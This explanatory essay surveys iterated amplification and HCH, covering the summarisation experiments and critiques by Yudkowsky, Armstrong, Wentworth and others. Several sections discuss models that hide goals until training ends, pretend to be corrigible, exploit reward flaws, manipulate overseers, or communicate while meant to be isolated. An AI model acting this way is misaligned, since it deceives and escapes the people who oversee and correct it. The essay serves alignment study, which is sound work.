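Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five tasks of this kind and compared it with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model learns from correct answers. The table shows how many times they used the procedure that serves as H.

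| Task | Typical question | Uses of the splitting procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of a permutation | Where does x end up after 45 steps? | 7,000 |
| Chains of definitions | What is x, if it depends on y and z? | 6,000 |
| Connected groups | What label does x's group have? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries matching a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |

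Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification also trained X on a great many examples, but the models produced them, so an expert would have had to supply only the thousands of splits in the table. X learned almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers, but each question took about twice as much computation because the two models had to work out an answer before X could learn from it.

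In the shortest-path task, H sometimes asks X the same question it is trying to answer. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, H gets X's current guess and a second candidate, which may be a random neighbour of x, then asks which is closer to y. Under the definition of HCH, circular questions can make a wrong answer self-confirming, but in this task H can check directly whether two points are neighbours, which gives X some true answers to build on.

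However, H in all of these experiments was a program the researchers had written to split each task, not a person. Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can split interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do it. They also expected realistic tasks to need many more examples of splitting. The experiments show that the training loop can be stable and efficient when someone has already worked out how to split the task.

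### Two hundred passages per novel

The main trial on a realistic task came three years later, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). Christiano helped to manage the team. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, but the training books averaged over 100,000 words.

Here too, a program did the splitting, cutting each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. As context, it also saw as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

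Paid labellers provided the training signal by writing summaries for the model to imitate or by choosing the better of two summaries. They compared each summary only with the text the model had summarised, which higher up the tree consisted of other summaries. This saved time, because reading and summarising a whole book took a labeller more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one small task. In the time needed for 100,000 small tasks, the labellers could have covered at most 2,000 books.

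To test the result, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. The labellers' summaries sometimes got the same scores but were significantly better on average.

Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. A version trained only by imitation produced a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that goes from Obama's expectation that politics will be brutal to a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, and then to American policy in the Middle East. The model also made mistakes because it had not read the surrounding text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for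 a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal.

Wu and colleagues thought some of these problems might be fundamental to splitting up a task. A detail in a mystery may seem unimportant until the last chapter. A novel may also show resentment building through small incidents, each too minor to include in its chapter's summary. The worker at the top then never learns about one of the book's main themes.

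The upper levels of the tree were also hard to train. Each time the model improved, its summaries changed, and so did the tasks above them. Labellers agreed less about which answer was better when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Training on only the first group of passages and their combined summary worked about as well as training on entire trees, and the last model trained on entire trees was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues offered several possible explanations but couldn't rule out a bug. These results are discouraging for amplification, because the upper levels are where it is supposed to help people make judgements they couldn't make alone.

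The trial also left out half of the method, because Wu and colleagues never trained one model to go straight from a book to its summary. The finished system still had to run the tree for every book. GPT-3 couldn't take a whole book as input, and the researchers expected that a direct model would save little computation anyway, since most of it went into the bottom-level passages. The project therefore tested whether people can train a model by judging small pieces of a large task, but not whether the model can then do the task without splitting it up.

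### Copying answers or seeking approval

The 2018 experiments trained X by imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use rewards instead. The group would judge X's answers, and X would learn to give answers the group rates highly. A model that only imitates the group can at best match it, but a model trained with rewards can give better answers than the group's own, as long as the group can recognise them as better.

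In the book project, Wu and colleagues used a smaller version of GPT-3 to compare two ways of training a model to summarise single passages. They trained one model on 20,000 human summaries, and another on 10,000 human summaries and then on rewards learned from about 10,000 choices between two of the model's own summaries. The second model was clearly better. With half as much data, the two methods were about equal. Choosing between two summaries took 1.8 minutes, while writing one took 6.5.

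A model trained with rewards can come to favour whatever happens to score well. At one point GPT-3 strongly favoured summaries that began by saying that someone "reflects". The researchers started each new round of reward training from a model trained by imitation, partly to avoid building up such habits. A repeated opening in a book summary is easy to spot and does little harm, unlike a flaw in a safety argument that the group regularly overlooks. Imitation is safer in this respect because it doesn't reward the model for exploiting the group's mistakes, but the model will still copy them.

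### When a model can read the whole book

Models can now take in far more text than GPT-3 could, which has changed the summarising task. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) still split books and merged the summaries, but used pieces of up to 180,000 tokens. Its 26 recent novels averaged 121,000 tokens, so a typical one fitted into a single piece. People who had already read the books checked the summaries claim by claim. They rated 91% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries as faithful to the book. Claude 3 Opus had the largest pieces, while GPT-4 scored 78% with pieces of 2,048 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same as GPT-4 with pieces of 100,000 tokens, so the size of the pieces can't be the whole explanation.

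*FABLES* also shows why it is hard to check a summary in small pieces. About half of the false claims could be refuted only by indirect reasoning about the story. Claude 3 Opus was unreliable at finding false claims even when given the whole book. *LongNovel* (2026), a newer set of tests, likewise requires a checker to compare distant chapters. OpenAI's labellers saved most of their time by not reading the books, so they would have had little chance of finding such errors.

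According to *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), merging was still one of the most popular ways to summarise very long texts in early 2025, but even the strongest models couldn't produce faithful summaries with it. Adding relevant passages from the original text during merging improved the results. Wu and colleagues had a similar idea in 2021. They wanted to let labellers consult the book when the lower-level summaries were confusing, but GPT-3's limits and the extra complexity ruled it out.

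By 2026 researchers could give a model a whole book. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on 25 classics. The models usually wrote more complete summaries with the full text than from memory, but some summaries from memory did better, including some of *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The comparison relied mainly on models as judges, and people checked a sample.

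The strongest models' summaries now cover a novel about as thoroughly as people's do. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 novels with the ones on Wikipedia. The human summaries left out 22% of chapters on average, while GPT-5.4's left out 17%. Most of the models, including GPT-5.4, gave more weight to endings than people did. The study measured which chapters a summary drew on and didn't check every statement for accuracy.

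A single model can now do what Wu and colleagues thought would need a much larger context window. Developers achieved this without amplification, by building models that could read more text at once and training them in other ways. They don't need to split the task among workers to produce a summary, though splitting may still help people check it.

### What a rival could learn

A developer who uses amplification has to worry about competitors who don't. Doubling the computation might be acceptable for the sake of safety. The more serious problem is that X can learn only what the group can work out, while a competitor's model can learn anything that improves its results, whether or not a person could explain it.

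Suppose a competing developer trains a model on the records of thousands of transit projects, and it becomes very good at predicting which designs will run into trouble. The model may be unable to explain its predictions, like an engineer who has a bad feeling about a tunnel and can say only that such feelings have usually been right. A tree of workers could look up the costs and the geology and still never reach the same judgement. In that case, a model trained to match the tree won't learn to make that judgement either, and the city may prefer the competitor's model.

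Christiano illustrates the resulting choice with an AI that designs a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or they can reject it because they don't understand it, permanently giving up many of the things AI could do for them.

In 2020 Christiano called some of what a model learns "inaccessible information". If a model predicts what Alice will say next, its developers can check the predictions against what she says, so this information is accessible. To predict her well, the model may also have to represent her thoughts, which nobody can check. Some uncheckable facts are still accessible by Christiano's definition, because a model that learns to report checkable facts may also report these correctly. For example, a model trained to predict the next day's events might also predict the next month's. He doubted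 that a model trained to predict Alice's words would explain her thoughts without some extra mechanism for putting them into words.

Developers could try to train the model to explain what Alice is thinking by rewarding plausible, consistent answers. The basic problem Christiano saw is that this might produce a model that works out which answer would most please its trainers, instead of one that translates its knowledge of Alice into an honest answer. Both would do equally well on every test the developers could devise, and the model that pleases its trainers might be simpler to learn. It would do better than the honest model if the developers accidentally rewarded answers for sounding right when they were wrong.

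People care about many things they can't check directly, such as whether another person is really happy or whether someone secretly controls their computer. Christiano compared ignoring such things to running a company entirely by experiments on easily measured results. The company would let its code become unmaintainable and use up its customers' goodwill, because neither would show up in the measurements. A competitor that understood this damage would have an advantage. Humanity is in danger if some AI systems can use such inaccessible information to gain power and the systems that help people cannot. A dangerous system could have any long-term goal that its training can specify, while a helpful one needs the particular goal of human flourishing.

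Readers disagreed about how much this counts against amplification. Shah thought it reasonably likely that AI systems' reasoning, like people's, would keep working when extended over long periods. In that case, the main danger would be systems that applied it to the wrong goals. Another reader expected any method for getting at the hidden knowledge to make the system either less safe or less capable. A model trained to imitate people has to work out what a person would come up with, which may always put it at a disadvantage to an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which can use everything it knows to make them.

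### How Christiano changed direction

By 2020 Christiano no longer thought it very plausible that amplification or debate could solve alignment on their own, however capable AI became. He expected that they would eventually miss something a model knew and the group could not work out. He still considered iterated amplification the best concrete strategy for scaling up. When Wei Dai asked whether he had become more pessimistic about it, he said no. He said he was trying to identify the hardest cases, which he expected to be hard for other approaches too.

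Getting a model to report such knowledge later became known as eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers look for a training method that produces the honest translator rather than the model that says what its trainers want to hear. One later reader described Christiano's work on inaccessible information as a stepping stone to this research. Amplification still had some place in his thinking, since one possible approach he listed was to use one version of a model to help check the next, before the later version became too different to supervise.

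Wentworth remembered the change differently in 2022, saying that in the summer of 2019 he had asked Christiano what the fallback plan was for when Ought's experiments failed. Christiano had "basically said" that he would go back to more foundational research, and three years later, in Wentworth's view, he had. This is one critic's memory of a conversation, and he misremembered when the relay took place. Disappointing experiments may have played some part, but the reason Christiano gave in his own writing would apply even if they had gone well, because people can be very good at splitting problems and still be unable to bring out what a model has learned by trial and error.

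### Models trained to split

Some researchers keep the idea of small, checkable pieces but have a model split the task. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) argue that people struggle to split very complex tasks, and propose training a reasoning model to do it. A second AI, of roughly human ability and already aligned with human values, would solve each piece and judge the result. The reasoning model would then combine the solutions, and a program would check whether the complete answer was correct. Developers could regularly retrain the second AI as people's values changed.

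The reasoning model would earn rewards both for a correct final answer and for pieces that the second AI approved of. This responds to the competitiveness objection, because the model could discover ways to split a problem that no person would think of. Some evidence already suggests that part of this is possible. Mai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a model learned to split programming problems to help people solve them. They also cite DeepSeek-R1, which learned to plan and correct itself through rewards for answers that a program could verify.

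But Mai and colleagues report no experiments with the scheme as a whole. It requires a program that can recognise a correct answer, and no such program exists for a question such as which transit system a city should build. The reward, as they write it, also adds up the scores for all the pieces, so if those scores are positive, a model could get a higher reward by dividing its work into many trivial pieces. A developer who noticed this problem could correct it by averaging the scores.

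The proposal depends on individually good steps producing a good overall result. Mai and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with an AI that has to book a restaurant for a group. It has three harmless tools: one asks a person for their favourite restaurants, one finds a restaurant that everyone likes, and one books a table. Used in that order, they produce one sensible booking. But the AI could also book a table at every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one they all like, and someone who judged each step separately would approve all of them.

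Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how the model can combine pieces, and keeping the pieces large enough that most of the reasoning happens inside them, where the second AI can judge it. They would also have the model summarise its complete solution for the second AI to assess. For this to reveal the extra bookings, the summary would have to mention them, but the model that made the bookings would also write the summary.

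## Do good intentions survive amplification?

The AI that booked a table at every restaurant meant no harm, and each of its steps looked sensible. Amplification is supposed to be safe because careful training can prevent such results at every round. The argument for this is an induction, like showing that a row of dominoes will fall by showing that the first one falls and that each one knocks over the next. Call the first model A₀, and the model after *n* rounds Aₙ:

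1. A₀ is trustworthy.
2. If Aₙ is trustworthy, so is a group made up of a person and several copies of Aₙ.
3. If that group is trustworthy, so is Aₙ₊₁, a model carefully trained to stand in for it.

If all three statements are true, every model in the series is trustworthy, however capable it becomes.

"Trustworthy" has a modest meaning here. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes assistants that only try to help their operators and never try to kill or manipulate them, but can still make mistakes. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) adds that Christiano doesn't claim such a system would never misunderstand a command or cause a catastrophe by accident.

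The first statement is the easiest to accept, because A₀ can be a weak question-answering model with too little time to think of anything dangerous that its overseer would miss. The other two need a more unusual property. Christiano confirmed to one critic that a trustworthy model must also judge its successor in a way that preserves trustworthiness, including the successor's ability to judge the model after that. The critic expected most definitions of this property to fail. Some would not carry over from one model to the next. Others would carry over only because they already contained everything people value, so the induction would add nothing.

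Statement 2 is about whether the tree is safe, and statement 3 is about whether training copies it safely. A commenter on Saunders's post called these the "target" and "hitting the target". Evolution is an example of missing a good target. Natural selection rewarded creatures for passing on their genes, but it produced humans, who care about many other things. The commenter thought amplification was real progress on choosing a target, but found the problem of hitting it "super-worrying", for amplification and probably for every approach based on machine learning.

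### Good people in a system they don't understand

Yudkowsky's first objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* concerns the tree of workers. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle argued that the whole system can't understand Chinese if the person in it doesn't. Yudkowsky thought it could. His point was that if the system orders a meal in Chinese, the person inside can't influence what it orders. The people simulating a computer chip in the earlier example are in the same position.

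Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts don't guarantee a trustworthy whole. But he wrote that "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens". He thought bad aims came from the wrong sort of optimisation, in which a process searches through many options and keeps whatever scores best. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them without adding any harmful optimisation, and repeat.

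Yudkowsky suspected that the group would get its ability from this kind of search. Many workers who aren't very clever might unknowingly be running a genetic algorithm, which keeps varying candidate answers and retaining the best. If "best" means whatever the workers approve of most, and the result is much cleverer than they are, he expected it to fool them. Christiano accepted that this would put them "back to square one". They disagreed about whether a group can become more capable in any other way. Christiano thought this depended on how well problems can be split.

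Workers can also start a harmful search by accident. In Christiano's *Universality and security amplification*, the workers first ask what the user wants, then which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound harmless, but suppose the user is a mayor who wants short journeys at low cost. The best way to achieve that might include hiding a flaw in the transit plan so that the mayor doesn't cancel it. The workers could probably avoid this by asking instead what the mayor would want the assistant to do next, since the mayor would want to hear about the flaw. In Zhu's example, a company wants more revenue from YouTube. One group of agents decides to increase the number of views, and another, which doesn't know the purpose, does so by counting every view three times.

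Christiano thought the workers would need more than good sense to avoid such mistakes. They would have to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and he was hopeful mainly because he expected researchers to work that out. So even in his own account, the second statement of the induction needs a theory that didn't exist yet, as well as good intentions.

### Imitation that is almost right

Yudkowsky was most interested in the idea of imitating people exactly, because it would avoid a problem he called "X-and-only-X". Suppose a developer trains a model to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. If the model perfectly imitated a person who would never hide a transmitter in a program, it would not hide one either,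 and the developer would not need to check for one.

Whether an imperfect imitation is safe depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky thought a copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points less intelligent would be fairly safe. But a copy guaranteed only to pass for human in conversation might differ in any way that people can't detect. He also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one whose games scholars can't tell from that player's own. A model able to imitate people this closely might therefore be dangerous even before the first round of amplification.

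As Yudkowsky remembered it, an earlier version of Christiano's plan dealt with untrustworthy imitators by training a million of them, in the hope that at least one was honest. Developers would then compare their predictions with what real people wrote and discard the dishonest ones. Yudkowsky estimated how long this would take. Suppose the group exchanges a quadrillion messages, and false ones in a billion places would be enough to corrupt the result. A dishonest model then has to move only a millionth of its probability from true messages to false ones, so each comparison with a real person counts against it by about one part in a million. After *n* comparisons, the odds against it are roughly

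> e^(n / 1,000,000) to 1.

Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 7 million comparisons. Some of a million dishonest models would get lucky, so Yudkowsky doubled the figure to 14 million. Each comparison takes a person a day, so the total is about 38,000 years of work.

Christiano guessed that better mathematics could reduce this to a few comparisons per dishonest model, but he had already become pessimistic about the approach for other reasons. He agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted a smarter overseer, with some access to the new model's internal workings, to judge whether the model's actions had hidden purposes. He also wanted ways to find the situations in which a model would behave worst. With both, an imitation could be much less competent than the original without being dangerous. Neither method existed, and he wrote that if either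 proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

The amplified group is supposed to be the overseer, which is why each round of training is small. Zhu compares the procedure to taking two steps forward and one step back, because the new model is stronger than the copies in the group but much weaker than the group as a whole. Christiano said that people can have the help of an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before they have to align one with an IQ of 200.

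Checking every answer thoroughly would take too much work, so Zhu proposes random audits with harsh penalties, like those for tax evasion. Suppose a model gains 1 point by cheating unnoticed, and the group audits 1% of its answers. The penalty must be more than 99 points for cheating to lose points on average. If the group recognises only half the cheating it audits, the penalty must be more than 199 points. No penalty can deter a kind of cheating that the group never recognises. Zhu expects honesty to be the easiest way for a model to pass a thorough audit but admits that nothing guarantees the model's explanations will match its reasoning.

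### Small flaws over many rounds

A model can be trustworthy in almost every situation and still fail in a few. Yudkowsky called such faults "squiggles" and compared them to adversarial examples, inputs that look ordinary to a person but make a model give the wrong answer. He expected every training method then in use to leave some. In iterated amplification, a flawed model helps train the next one, and a group's unusual questions may be especially likely to trigger the model's flaws.

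Christiano said he wanted a model that never fails catastrophically, meaning in a way that people can't recover from, rather than one that exactly reproduces a complicated pattern of behaviour. The model could keep a wide margin around anything irreversible. Ordinary mistakes would do little harm, because developers could keep training the model on the questions it was getting. One commenter doubted that the margin would help with a task as large as preventing a nuclear war, because avoiding catastrophe is then part of every decision, and a model with a mistaken view of the world will make many related bad decisions at once.

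Christiano hoped to rule out rare failures by having the amplified group search for inputs on which the new model would behave badly. The group would search repeatedly, so it would only have to be good at finding them on average. If each search has a 10% chance of missing an existing flaw, and the misses are independent, five searches will all miss it only once in 100,000 cases.

A reader replied that a group could do well on average and still fail to find the flaws in the one model that mattered. Christiano answered that the group would keep examining the model currently in training, so constant failure there would lower its average. About half of its training tasks might be searches of this kind. But when a search finds nothing, the group can't tell whether it missed a flaw unless a later search finds one. If all the copies have the same blind spot, later searches will miss the same flaws.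 Christiano accepted that if the group couldn't do the task, "we are just screwed anyway".

### A learner with aims of its own

The most dangerous flaw would be a hidden goal. Yudkowsky thought that any training process powerful enough to find a good predictor of human judgement must search through candidates about as complex as a human mind. One of those candidates might have a goal of its own and predict well only because that helps it survive training. The goal would have arisen without anyone putting it there, in much the same way that natural selection produced humans.

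In a discussion of Zhu's FAQ, a commenter described a model that spends 99% of its thinking on being helpful and 1% on working out whether it is still in training. It behaves exactly as a trustworthy model would throughout training, but turns against its users if it concludes that training is over. Christiano thought developers could give those searching for bad behaviour an advantage over such a model. They might set its internal activity directly, without finding an input that produces it. Or they could look for any situation in which the model thinks something even slightly suspicious, which is easier than finding one in which it acts against its users. He called it an open question whether these methods would find a dangerous situation in the laboratory before the model encountered one in use.

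Five years later, FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) pointed to a related weakness in many safety proposals, their use of helper models to train or check a main model. FAR AI expects the helpers to have exploitable flaws. It rates the main model's ability to exploit them as high in the version of iterated amplification that trains by imitation, and as medium in debate and in training on human feedback. But a model that only imitates should have less incentive to exploit these flaws, and FAR AI rates that incentive as low for ordinary imitation learning.

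The induction also assumes that copies of a model attend only to their own questions. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating. Those agents weren't part of an amplification scheme, but a developer can't assume that copies are isolated just because the design calls for it.

### Is corrigibility easy to learn?

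If each person in a long chain passes on instructions a little inaccurately, the last one may end up working towards something quite different. Zhu raises this problem for 100 rounds of amplification. Christiano answers that the models have to pass on corrigibility, not a complete account of what people want. In particular, they have to pass on the habit of checking with their overseers whenever they are unsure what those overseers would approve of.

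Christiano has two reasons to think this is possible. One is that corrigibility has a simple core. He says a model needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they would object to being killed. The other is that corrigibility should repair itself, because a somewhat corrigible model helps its overseers find its faults and make it more corrigible. Zhu compares this to extreme caution, because a very cautious person also wants to know about the dangers they have overlooked.

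Yudkowsky agreed that the core of corrigibility is probably simpler than the whole of human values, but he didn't think training would find it. He thought deference goes against the way capable minds naturally work. He compared a deferential AI to a highly intelligent mind that believes 51 is prime, though it is 3 × 17. Such a mind could exist, and could keep the belief while improving itself in every other way, but nobody is likely to produce one by collecting examples of how people would behave if 51 were prime. He also imagined a person raised to defer to aliens who eat babies. Someone of ordinary intelligence might manage it, but he found it hard to imagine the deference lasting if that person became ten times as intelligent and could rewrite their own mind.

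Another reader answered that the two cases differ because believing that 51 is prime is a factual mistake, which learning more will tend to correct. Wanting to help other people and let them make their own decisions isn't that kind of mistake, so greater intelligence needn't remove it. Christiano replied instead that his plan keeps training the model as situations change, so it doesn't need corrigibility learned in one situation to carry over to very different ones. He is concerned with whether a group can work together without adding harmful optimisation, and with how much larger a model has to be to behave corrigibly on every input.

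A third reader pointed out that seeming corrigible may be as stable as being corrigible. A model that spends 1% of its thoughts on betrayal also accepts corrections until it no longer has to. Christiano replied that such a model was never in the basin of attraction around corrigibility. The basin protects only against gradual drift, so developers still need another way to detect a model that is only pretending to be corrigible.

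Yudkowsky also doubted that repeating the process achieves anything. He wrote that people build aeroplanes by understanding aerodynamics, not by joining birds into platforms and then joining the platforms together. Likewise, he argued, anyone who can tell which small steps of reasoning add up to a safe and intelligent whole could use that knowledge to build a safe AI directly. Christiano largely agreed, and saw this as a good reason to expect amplification to be hard. He thought a safe way to amplify a model could probably also produce a safe AI without any training rounds, but only with an enormous amount of computation. The training rounds make the method practical, much as AlphaZero's training did for a slow search for good moves.

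Zhu reports that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole programme if corrigibility turned out to be unlearnable or fragile. Very little has happened since to settle whether it is. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Max Harms argues that the only safe design for a very capable AI is one that defers entirely to its operators and has no values of its own, and that no AI company is working on such a design.

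### Trustworthy at which tasks?

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objected in 2018 that the induction treats trustworthiness as a property of the model alone. He thought it depends on what the model is doing and how much power it has. For example, a spam filter is safe as long as it can only sort messages, but may not be if it can influence who sends them. Even if Aₙ is trustworthy at its present tasks with its present powers, the next step of the induction requires Aₙ₊₁ to be trustworthy at harder tasks with greater powers, so preserving Aₙ's trustworthiness isn't enough.

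Armstrong also doubted that a worker can know whether a task is harmless without knowing its purpose. An AI driving someone to an important meeting might be right to run over a pigeon if the bird is one of thousands in an overcrowded city, but not if it is the last male of its species. To act well, the worker needs either the full context or instructions that cover every such case. Giving the worker the full context would defeat the point of asking small, separate questions, and writing the instructions would be about as hard as the original alignment problem.

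Armstrong compared the person in each round to a king who depends on his ministers. The person can't read everything, so copies of the model summarise the evidence and predict what each plan would do. The copies can steer the person without lying, by choosing what to mention first and what to leave out. They don't need to coordinate to do this, because copies of one model can all have the same bias. Armstrong thought there might be no neutral way to summarise, since people's preferences are partly contradictory and partly unformed, and any account of the options helps shape them.

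Wei Dai replied that Armstrong had left out corrigibility, which is meant to stop the ministers from steering the king. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, argued that corrigibility only moves the problem, because beyond simple cases a model can't keep a person in control without first working out what that person values. This matters more as the model's decisions have larger and longer-lasting effects. For example, an assistant that recommends a transit system will influence how people live for decades, including what they come to want from a city. Christiano answered that if there is a useful concept of corrigibility, it has "definitely not been pinned down yet", and that no known training method would ensure it.

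Armstrong's most specific worry was that the process might make the models manipulative without anyone wanting it. Suppose a person asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops them all as soon as one produces something acceptable. Training the next model on this rewards whatever gets accepted fastest. He guessed that after about four rounds the models would be extremely good at manipulating the person, and that the person would by then have only corrupted tools for discovering it. He thought each problem like this could probably be patched, but didn't want to rely on having thought of them all.

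### Messages that spread because they persuade

Wentworth described a similar process in 2022, in a tree where every worker is doing their best. A worker far down the tree ignores the question and sends back a reply that begins "the top-level question asker urgently needs to know X!", followed by an argument. Each worker above passes the message up because they find the argument convincing, whether or not X is true.

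In a huge tree, many such messages compete. Suppose 10,000 of them start at the bottom. Most are of ordinary quality, and each worker who reads one has a 50% chance of passing it on. But 1% are unusually persuasive and have a 90% chance. After ten such decisions, the expected numbers left are

> 9,900 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 10 ordinary messages, and 100 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 persuasive ones.

Persuasive messages have grown from 1% of the total to more than three-quarters. A larger tree produces more messages, so it is more likely to contain one that almost nobody can resist. In effect, the process is a search for persuasive arguments, although no one in the tree decided to run one. Using several copies of a person at each step helps little, because an argument that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

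Christiano had recognised this danger in *Universality and security amplification*, which lists selection among the ideas spreading through a group as one of two main ways in which corrigible people could form an incorrigible group. He thought the problem could probably be solved, but called it "pretty complicated and confusing". Shah also thought it might be a major problem, but said there was little real-world evidence that it is enough by itself to make teams useless.

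One commenter thought HCH was especially vulnerable because its workers mostly read each other's arguments, while a scientist with a persuasive theory eventually has to test it. The commenter suggested giving the workers regular contact with experiments, through people in a laboratory who could consult HCH and check many of its answers.

Wentworth said that being able to run experiments would make him a lot more optimistic. He thought copies of himself might cope even without experiments, because they would be watching for persuasive nonsense, but he wasn't confident of that and expected most other people to do much worse. He thought selection for persuasive nonsense already does significant damage to human civilisation, even though it has plenty of laboratories. Experiments also help least when results take years, as they do for transit systems.

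### Messages too short to mislead

Christiano's proposed defence is security amplification, which means combining workers into a group that is harder to mislead than any of its members. It is meant to counter an "attack", a message that reliably makes every copy stop cooperating. Such a message might be a clever argument, a threat or a trick that nobody has thought of. The voting described earlier instead protects against random failures, such as one copy in a million being in a destructive mood.

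Splitting tasks is meant to ensure that no worker sees a message complicated enough to be an attack. Suppose the simplest attack on a person has complexity *a*, and that workers can split any question until its pieces have complexity *k* or less. If *k* is smaller than *a*, no piece can mislead the worker who reads it. An attack on the group would have to be more complicated than *a* and still work after the group had split it up. A group made of such groups should be even harder to mislead.

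Christiano measures complexity by how unlikely someone would be to come up with a question by chance. If μ(Q) is the probability that a person asked for a random question would produce Q, then

> complexity of Q = −log₂ μ(Q).

A person can produce a random question by thinking of a bigger one and picking one of its subquestions. "When did this happen?" can come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu, so it is more likely than either. Christiano assumed that people use this method half the time. If each question has 16 subquestions, the chance of then picking any particular one is 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. Since 32 = 2⁵, a subquestion is simpler than its parent if it leaves out at least 5 bits of information. He didn't think this was the right definition, but hoped someone would find a better one.

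He then asked how many questions people could test for attacks. Someone who writes one every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces over 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about 2 million. Deliberately looking for dangerous questions should make the search at least ten times as efficient. He therefore judged that a search equivalent to 100 million random questions was realistic, and he felt fairly safe relying on none of that many being an attack. He felt unsafe with 10³⁰ questions, and he didn't know where between those two numbers the danger would begin.

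Saunders worked out roughly how much a worker could see under each limit:

| What the worker sees | 10⁸ possible messages | 10³⁰ possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Any phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

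The second row is easy to check. With 10,000 choices for each word, there are 10,000² = 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. Messages in typical English can be longer because it is predictable, so designers can leave out the many word combinations nobody would write. Saunders calls the arrangement low-bandwidth oversight. In high-bandwidth oversight, the worker can read as much as time allows.

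Workers pass longer material through the tree as pointers, without reading it. Christiano imagined a worker who breaks down on reading the words "not playing solitaire". In the low-bandwidth version, one worker might see only "not", another "playing" and a third "solitaire", while others combine the meanings without seeing the whole sentence. An unreasonably convincing argument is harder to deal with, because someone has to decide whether it is sound. He hoped workers could judge each step abstractly and then judge whether they had been right to find it convincing, but he could imagine an argument that passed every such check and was still wrong. He later added that the basic approach was still plausible but that this procedure couldn't work by itself.

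### What short messages cost

A person who can read only two arbitrary words at a time can't use most of what they know. Christiano's example is translating a French sentence when no worker is allowed to see the whole sentence. The translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may no longer know French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer". He hoped such a group could still become as intelligent as necessary by learning when to trust outside sources, including human translators.

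Christiano tried something similar with pictures, in a game for two debaters and a judge. One debater might say that a picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defend this by saying that two lines meet at an angle of 60 degrees at the left ear, and so on down to a single pixel, the only part of the picture the judge could see. After three rounds of the game, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify pictures. Three rounds are very little evidence, and people don't recognise cats by working through arguments like this.

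That difference matters because people liked HCH for its human way of thinking. Saunders points out that a worker limited to a fixed set of messages can be replaced by a lookup table. Low-bandwidth oversight therefore has the same drawback as the strictest of his three versions of HCH, which is that researchers have to work out the reasoning in advance.

Before training starts, researchers would have to know how to split tasks into tiny pieces without causing a harmful search like the one about the mayor's values. They would also need a clearer definition of corrigibility and a procedure for answering philosophical questions that no worker could understand as a whole. Christiano thought that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50% chance it would rest on an explicit core of reasoning that researchers understood, and a 50% chance it would rest on a messy one learned from people.

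Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he realised that Christiano's optimism mostly concerned the low-bandwidth version. Supporters could easily be drawn to one version while assuming it has the security of the other. Saunders still saw a use for workers who read whole questions, perhaps for a limited time and on limited tasks while researchers look for something better. But these workers can be misled and can then mislead others, and each copy added to the tree makes this more likely.
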